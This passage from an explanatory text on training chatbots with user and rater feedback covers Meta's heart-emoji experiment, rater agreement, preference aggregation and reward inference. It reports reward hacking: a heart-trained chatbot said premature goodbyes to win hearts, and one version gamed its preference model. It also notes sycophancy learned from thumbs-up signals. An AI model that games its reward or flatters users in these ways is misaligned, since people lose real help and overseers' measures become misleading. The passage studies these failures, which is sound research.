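A live experiment at Meta was a harder test of the idea that users expose cheating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to attract heart emojis. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart by holding a finger on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would still be active in the second week. The odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of a person's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to stay.

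Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. The researchers therefore combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' judgements.

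They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the largest rise was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The smaller rise is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many.

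The farewells were a reward hack. Users often leave a heart when they sign off, so a goodbye predicts a heart. The version that gave hearts the most weight began saying goodbye to people who had not finished, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

The hearts that the company was counting did not reveal this trick, because real users gave them at a higher rate. The researchers found the trick by reading responses. The extra farewells probably explain little of the 28% rise. In the training data, a message with "bye" was about twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. If that held in live use, the extra farewells would account for less than a tenth of the rise.

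Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People may have enjoyed those conversations more, but the rate of hearts does not measure whether they got better help. The fall in the helpfulness score suggests that at least some of them did not get better help. The researchers preferred the version with the lower weight, which showed no repeated goodbyes and lost less helpfulness.

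### Why Meta's character team relied on raters

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, put less trust in user signals. They trained classifiers to predict five reactions: continuing the chat, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently. In a small study, these two also agreed closely with the preference model trained on annotators' choices. This agreement makes them safer to use but less informative, because user signals that match the annotators' choices can't reveal the annotators' mistakes.

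Even these two predictions train the chat model only indirectly, by helping to rank candidates in rejection sampling. The software generates several replies to a logged message, scores them, and keeps the best one if it passes a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the kept replies. Because the software can only choose among replies that existing models produce, a flaw in the score has less scope to distort the chat model than in reinforcement learning, which can keep pushing the model towards whatever scores well.

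Nie and colleagues found several such flaws. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an earlier clarifying question, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite fault. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up during the pleasantries at the end of a chat, so the classifier learns to favour flattery. The team compares this to sycophancy in ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it told people what they wanted to hear.

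The surrounding conversation causes two more flaws. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions from the type of chat without evaluating the reply. It can also detect the user's mood in earlier messages and treat it as an effect of the latest reply.

The annotators' preference model could also be exploited. When the team trained version 12, the preference model for user traffic rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%, which suggests that version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model without improving overall. In live use, people spent no more time with it than with its predecessor. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything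 above 65% as a warning, although this rule is based on a single clear failure.

The team judges each version by two measures of engagement over a seven-day test. Breadth is the average share of the week's periods in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used it. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven improved on the version they were tested against. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12 gained 0.05% in breadth and lost 2.9% in depth.

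Some of these gains came from changes other than feedback. For instance, adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test. Engagement is also not the same as benefit, since a character that keeps a lonely person chatting until 3 a.m. scores well on depth. Other abilities declined. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta had built it from.

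*CharacterFlywheel* also provides evidence for Cursor's view that feedback should be fresh, which Cursor's posts support with theory but no experiment. Meta trained two copies of one model, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both copies generated new replies during training, so the comparison measures the effect of recent conversations but not of recent replies.

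The annotators' choices also went out of date quickly. Preference models trained on choices from live chats up to a given date predicted the choices in later batches only 50% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One model scored 54.6% on the batch from December 2024, and its successor, whose training data included choices from that batch, scored 66.9%. Meta released about one version a month, so each version's reward models had been only partly trained to judge the conversations its users would have.

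### Learning from what the user says next

A thumbs-up rates a reply as a whole, but users can explain what was wrong with it in a follow-up message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use such messages to train a language model without a reward model. Their method, a form of self-distillation, relies on the model often being able to correct its answer when given the complaint.

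The software calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice. It first uses only the conversation that the model had when it replied. It then adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use this message as guidance. For the i-th token, the training signal is the log-ratio

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, o is the user's follow-up, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the reply before it, and π is the probability that the model gives the token. Training reinforces tokens that the follow-up makes more likely, where A_i is positive, and suppresses tokens that it makes less likely, where A_i is negative.

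In the researchers' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that she asked for only YES or NO. To illustrate the calculation with invented probabilities, suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 and gives it 0.95 after reading the complaint. The log-ratio is ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, so training barely changes that token's probability. The probability of the comma after "YES" might fall from 0.60 to 0.03, which gives ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. Training then makes the comma much less likely and stopping after "YES" more likely.

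The word "water" may get a much smaller penalty than the comma, because the second calculation keeps the original reply up to "water", and after "YES" and a comma, more text is likely to follow with or without the complaint. The method can thus put most of the penalty on the place where the reply went wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot do.

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the reply. When one user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 times 4, the log-ratios were close to zero across the whole email, so training would have changed almost nothing. A conversation that ends after one reply provides no signal, and about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the researchers' main data set ended this way. The method cannot distinguish users who left satisfied from users who gave up.

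The remaining 14,000 conversations contained about 50,000 follow-ups from real users talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. After training on them, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. It also improved on tests of instruction-following, creative writing and general knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

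These conversations had already been filtered for signs of feedback, which kept about 3% of a larger collection. With a random sample of the same size from the full collection, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7% on AlpacaEval and its score on the difficult prompts fell slightly. The method therefore tolerates irrelevant messages but works better when they are removed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that a model could adapt to one user's preferences within 50 interactions and reverse that adaptation when the preferences changed, but AI models simulated the users in those tests.

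They argue theoretically that the log-ratio reflects what the user wants. Under idealised assumptions about how people choose follow-ups and how the model takes them into account, the average log-ratio for a whole reply equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the reply's value to the user and log Z(x, y) is a normalising term. But the normalising term also depends on the reply. If one reply is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever she says next, the formula gives exactly zero for both. The argument therefore does not show that training favours the more valuable reply, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

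The method also learns from follow-ups without checking whether they are accurate or well meant. If a user insists on a false claim and the model accepts it after reading her message, training will make the model more likely to accept the claim before anyone insists on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the signal does not distinguish benign users from those trying to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

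Cursor has used a similar technique with hints that do not come from users. The Indian Express reports that when Composer 2.5 called an unavailable tool, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and used the model's changed probabilities as the teacher. This lets the company control the content of the correction, but it loses what an actual user would have said.

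*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that learns from its environment's responses instead of the user's. The model extracts written lessons from records of its past attempts. A server then trains it to act as if those lessons were in its prompt, and the updated model collects more records. Success rates rose over successive rounds, but the tests used only two text-based puzzle games. Such games give accurate feedback, for example that a move hit a wall, but a user who says "that's wrong" may be mistaken.

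### What each signal could mean

Companies must decide what each of these signals means before training on it. Some of the alternative explanations below come from the systems described above, and others are ordinary possibilities that a company could not rule out from a log.

| Signal | What the company takes it to mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit kept | The code is good | The programmer has not checked it, the bug has not appeared yet, or the model attempted only safe edits |
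| Thumbs-up | The reply was good | The user was signing off politely or was pleased with an earlier reply, two patterns that Nie and colleagues found |
| Repeated request | The first answer failed | The user wants another version to compare, has changed her mind, or left something out the first time |
| Continued chat | The reply was engaging | The user is correcting a mistake, still lacks an answer, or has time to fill |
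| Rater's choice | Users would prefer this reply | The rater followed an instruction that users would not share, favoured the longer reply, or guessed |

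## The mathematical model of the person giving feedback

A company that trains on raters' choices needs a rule for how often those choices are wrong. Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the values of answers A and B to the person, and the positive number β measures how closely her choices follow those values. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability.

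With β at 1, a rater picks the better of two answers 62% of the time if the gap in value is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 98% if it is 4. If the answers are equally good, she picks each half the time. When one is better, she is always more likely to pick it, and she makes most of her mistakes when the two are close in value. This is a fair description of an honest rater who is sometimes careless.

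A β of 0 means she picks at random, and a very large β means she almost never errs. The prediction depends only on β times the gap, so doubling β and halving every value leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore usually set β to 1 and let training determine the scale of the reward model's values. The calculations below also set β to 1.

The Boltzmann model extends the formula to more than two options by making each option's probability proportional to e^(βr). With two options, it is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. If a robot's operator has three possible actions worth 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, she takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. In a task with many steps, an action's value includes what can be achieved after it.

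### Fitting scores to choices

To train a reward model, a developer collects requests x, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is now the reward model's score. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

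When 80% of raters prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 80% of comparisons that A wins but increase it by more on the other 20%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice between two options. The method finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, assuming people choose as the formula describes.

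At a gap of 10, the formula predicts one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, but even raters who are trying their best misclick far more often than that. Christiano and colleagues account for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random answers are wrong half the time, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%.

The formula also gives each answer one fixed value, regardless of who rates it or what the rater has seen before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether people praised or punished the same action depended on how the learner had behaved earlier. Lindner and El-Assady want models of people that vary with the person, the setting and time, though they expect such models to make learning harder.

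### Random mistakes and shared bias

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer A to B, but misclicks flip 20% of the labels at random. A then wins the 80% of comparisons it should win, less the fifth that are flipped, plus a fifth of those it should lose:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 instead of 1.39, but it still scores A higher, as it would at any rate of random flipping below 50%. With the noise, the developer needs nearly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is ahead. The smaller gap can also matter when a company adds several scores together, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety, because a noisier score has less influence on the total.

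Bias does more damage because more data reduces uncertainty without correcting the bias. Suppose answer B is worse than A by 0.5, but sounds so confident that raters overrate it by 1. B then seems 0.5 better to them, so it wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of comparisons. With 101 independent comparisons, B has a more than 99% chance of winning the majority. A reward model trained on a million comparisons would score B almost exactly 0.5 above A.

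A bias of 1 cannot reverse a true gap of 2, so it does the most harm when answers are similar in quality. One realistic source of bias is confidence, which raters may reward even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, warns. Raters may also overrate an answer because they cannot see its consequences. Whatever the cause, B's 62% is the same result that an answer truly 0.5 better would get.

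### What more raters can fix

If 101 raters each judge a comparison correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that on 10% of the comparisons most raters share a misconception, so each of them is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 101 will be wrong on about 98% of those items. Overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884

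or about 88%. With 1,001 raters, the majority is almost always right on the ordinary items and almost always wrong on the others, so accuracy reaches 90%. It stays there however many more people the company asks.

| Raters per comparison | All errors independent | Shared misconception on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 90% |

The company cannot tell from the votes which items belong to the bad 10%, because raters split about 60 to 40 on every item, favouring the right answer on most items and the wrong one on the rest. It would have to check the answers another way, such as by running the code or asking someone who does not share the misconception.

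Adding users does not make their errors more independent either. People who use the same product see the same layout and the same confident prose, and paid raters follow the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, a million users might all keep an edit because its bug appears only at the end of the month.

### Raters who want different things

In the cases so far, raters could miss a right answer, but they often disagree because they want different things, and nobody is mistaken. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context if the company pools everyone's choices anonymously. Other examples are the instruction she was following and, if it affects what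 she wants, the day of the week.

One example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather see something else, their feedback will train it to mention the grant less often.

Suppose that, compared with the alternative, the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning it does more good than harm. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, because each choice counts equally, regardless of how much is at stake.

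No algorithm could fix this using the same data. If the information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be better, but the students would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value.

With more than two answers, preference learning behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a reward model trained in the standard way, provided that the data are unlimited and include every pair equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

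Suppose an assistant can give a one-line answer, a short explanation or a padded explanation. Sixty percent of its users want brevity, so they rank the one-line answer first, the short explanation second and the padded one last. The other 40% want a reason, so they rank the short explanation first, the padded one second and the one-line answer last.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
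|---|---|---|
| One line | 60% | 0 |
| Short explanation | 70% | 0.31 |
| Padded explanation | 20% | −1.24 |

The short explanation gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer the one-line answer to it. It scores higher because it beats the padded explanation every time, while the one-line answer beats the padded explanation only 60% of the time. The fitted scores imply that 58% of users prefer the short explanation to the one-line answer, but only 40% do.

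This result is not necessarily bad, because no user likes the short explanation least, while 40% like the one-line answer least. But suppose the one-line answer is worth 3 to the 60% of users who want brevity, and the short explanation is worth 1 to everyone. The one-line answer would then have the higher average value, even if it were worth nothing to the other 40%. Most users would also prefer it, but training would still favour the short explanation.

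The order also depends on which answers the company compares. If the padded explanation is left out, the one-line answer ranks first. A change in the software that generates candidate answers could therefore change which style the reward model scores highest, even if no user changed her mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that the score learned from pooled comparisons depends on how the company samples them, as well as on the model and the loss, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

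Raters can exploit this too. If the users who want brevity falsely ranked the padded explanation above the short one, the short explanation would win only 40% of its comparisons on average, and the one-line answer would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known for rewarding this kind of misreporting, so disagreement between users also weakens the case for assuming that they are sincere. But to benefit, a group has to know roughly what the others want, and a single user among millions has little reason to misreport.

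Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a system can still learn to rank answers by their average value when people value them differently. Except with unusual distributions, this happens if the variation in people's values is independent from one answer to the next and follows the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it divides users far more than most topics do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a system that gives full weight to strong preferences could end up serving whoever has the most extreme ones.

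### Finding the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public data set that Anthropic collected. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on the whole set does not receive the rater's criterion as an input.

Several reward models scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other gave the harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets of comparisons scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time.

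Their alternative method estimates a range of values for each answer instead of one score. The answers explained 53% of the variation in estimated value on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% on the harmlessness comparisons alone. The drop shows that something outside the answers was affecting people's choices, and the method can detect this influence without a record of what it was. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, one version of the method preferred the harmful response only 13.4% of the time. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores.

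Pairwise comparisons can also hide the existence of groups among raters. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone guessed. Complete rankings would show the difference, because B would always come second, whereas guessing would put it there only a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers rather than pairwise choices.

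*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time raters take to choose. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. People with a strong preference reach the threshold sooner, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning all raters are equally cautious. This may be reasonable for paid raters doing one task without interruption, but a programmer who takes 40 seconds to accept a suggestion may have been interrupted.

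Some patterns of choice do not fit any set of scores. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would need a higher score than itself. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of reward models that use a single score. Such cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might settle the first, length the second and tone the third.

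The reward model still produces scores, but these can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with two answers of one kind, a and b, and two of another, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. The average log-odds of people's choices across pairs that mix the two kinds favour the first kind, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for the second. If one kind were flattering and the other frank, a company that checked only people's choices for a lean towards flattery could misjudge which way its reward model leans.

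### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never separate what people want from how they err. If they are right, a company cannot avoid the problems above just by studying how its users behave.

Suppose a remote operator uses a robot arm to put boxes on a shelf, but she always grips damp boxes too loosely and drops them. Several explanations fit her behavior. The obvious one is that she wants every box on the shelf and misjudges damp cardboard. She might also want the dry boxes on the shelf and the damp ones on the floor, in which case she is doing exactly what she intends. Or she might want all the boxes on the floor and be so bad at pursuing her goals that she nearly always does the opposite.

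Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills and biases. Her policy is then

π = p(R)

For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now reverse the reward as well:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

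If we reverse both an operator's reward and their planner, the process that turns reward into behaviour, the operator behaves identically in every situation. We therefore can't distinguish the original pair from the reversed pair by collecting more recordings. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour from that reward.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the original, because flipping the signs takes only a few extra instructions. The explanation that the operator wants exactly what she does is shorter still, they argue, because it needs only a description of her behaviour and a planner that takes whichever action has the highest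 immediate reward.

A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases. One well-known experiment showed that thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result about reversal for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples like the one above.

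The Bradley–Terry formula has the same ambiguity, because its predictions stay the same if β and every value change sign. Developers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Few would dispute that assumption, but it does not come from the data.

The ambiguity about bias is a more practical problem than the possibility that an operator is trying to drop every box, which nobody seriously believes. When raters prefer longer answers, their choices depend on the answers' real value plus any bias towards length, and a company can't tell from the comparisons how much is bias. If it subtracts the whole effect of length, it may overrule users who want the extra detail.

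Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, even though the impossibility result applies to people too. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. For example, someone might assume that an operator whose job is to shelve boxes wants them on the shelf, and that when she swears at a falling box she did not mean to drop it. Each assumption rules out many strange explanations, and a few might narrow the possibilities enough to infer the rest from data.

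Correcting for bias is harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of a puzzle about risky bets, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Lindner and El-Assady report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results. A company that corrects for a bias must therefore decide partly for itself what its users would want if they were thinking clearly.

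### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even good assumptions about people will be a little inaccurate. Researchers have studied how much this matters in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Their results apply most directly to operators' interventions and users' ordinary actions, and less directly to a rater's choice between two finished answers.

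In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the harm from people's irrationality with the harm from ignoring it. When the software had a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality, it sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

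One of their simulated people could see at most four steps ahead, so she went to a nearby reward because she did not see a better one farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice implied that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. A company could make the same mistake about a programmer who keeps a crude fix because she needs the program to run that afternoon and has not thought about maintaining it.

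How well the Boltzmann model tolerates such errors depends on what a developer needs from it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can still identify the best policy when a person's mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann pattern, provided she takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. This result applies to an operator who makes unusual mistakes but usually does the right thing, but not to someone whose most likely action is a mistake, such as the operator who always drops damp boxes.

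If the developer wants to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates an error only in β. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. Both models also lose their guarantees if they are wrong about how actions affect the world or about the person's discount rate, which is how much less she values a reward for each step she has to wait.

These results treat a learned reward as either right or wrong, so they don't show whether a small error in the discount rate does only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies the same way. They found that even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a distance of 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large.

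The problem arises when rewards and penalties cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives a person 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves on the next step. If she discounts future points by 1% per step, the penalty is worth 990 points now, so the visit gains her nothing and she ignores it. Software that assumes a 2% discount values the penalty at 980 and calculates a gain of 10. That gain could outweigh everything she cares about, and larger rewards and penalties would produce the same error from a smaller difference in discount rates.

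Skalse and Abate also show that two very different rewards can lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, someone who barely cares which of two routes she takes will choose each about half the time, whichever she slightly prefers. The two possible preferences rank the routes in opposite orders, so their measure counts mistaking one for the other as a total reversal, even though she would hardly mind the mistake.

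Both results describe the worst case over a very wide range of possible rewards. Few people's goals involve huge positive and negative rewards that exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the range might avoid some of the failures, but add that the developer would have to be sure the range still included the person's real reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too start with a worst case. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount but causes a very large error in the inferred reward. Her behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong et al. consider unlikely in practice.

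They then prove that the error is limited under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

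The model's error is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the limit. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task, and they warn that anyone who relied on the limit in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

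Their simulations supported the optimistic result for people who overestimated their control, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and used it to stand in for the real human. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

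The unknown reward in that test was a single number, the position of the landing pad. A chatbot's reward model has to represent far more and can be wrong in many more ways. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the proof assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

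A company could not easily check whether it was within the limit. To calculate the model's error, it would have to know how the assumed person would act given the real person's reward, which is what it is trying to find. It can test how well the model predicts new choices, but this may not reveal the error, because a model that has learned the raters' bias along with what they want will predict those choices very well.

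## How reliable feedback proves when it is measured

A company can test how reliable its raters' feedback is by asking two of them the same question, or by asking one of them twice. In 2022, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

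### How often raters agree

Later measurements fall in roughly the same range, although the models' answers have become much better. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that people comparing two models' answers to 300 prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time.

Agreement was lower on a harder task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers long research reports written by language models. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. On average, two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

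Researchers often correct such figures for lucky agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If raters choose each side equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, the reported value. The experts agreed more on topics where they could check the claims, with kappa at 0.503 for reports on law and regulation, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

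The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that their own model, at 65.7%, errs mostly on ambiguous pairs. Whether the limit holds depends on why the experts disagree. It holds if they agree perfectly on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. But if they share the same standards and each mislabels about 17% of all pairs by mistake, two experts will still agree 71.4% of the time, while a model that made no mistakes would match each of them 83% of the time.

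Raters agree unanimously less often as the number of raters and options grows. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five chose the same label for about a quarter of the turns.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how people want an assistant to use what it remembers. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, even if they are treated as independent. Choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". The Bradley–Terry formula would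 predict more inconsistency when people see little difference between two answers.

### Carelessness or a difference in values

An agreement rate alone can't show why people disagree. Suppose all of InstructGPT's contractors wanted the same things, but each picked the wrong answer 16% of the time. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they would agree

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

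of the time. Now suppose nobody slips, but on every comparison 84% of the contractors want one answer and 16% want the other. Two contractors picked at random will again agree 73% of the time. More raters would cure only the carelessness.

Asking people the same question again can show whether they disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ. Careless contractors would contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, while contractors with settled but different tastes would repeat their choices every time. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits people who make their usual choice 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Much of the disagreement in preference data may therefore come from people who waver rather than from groups who want different things.

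Psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies disagreed on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. All three scored every reply on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide.

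The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

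The three psychiatrists' scores also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason. One put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. If a reply sends someone straight to a crisis line, the first psychiatrist might give it a 5 and the second a 2. Training on the average of 3.5 would then push the model towards a reply that neither of them would choose.

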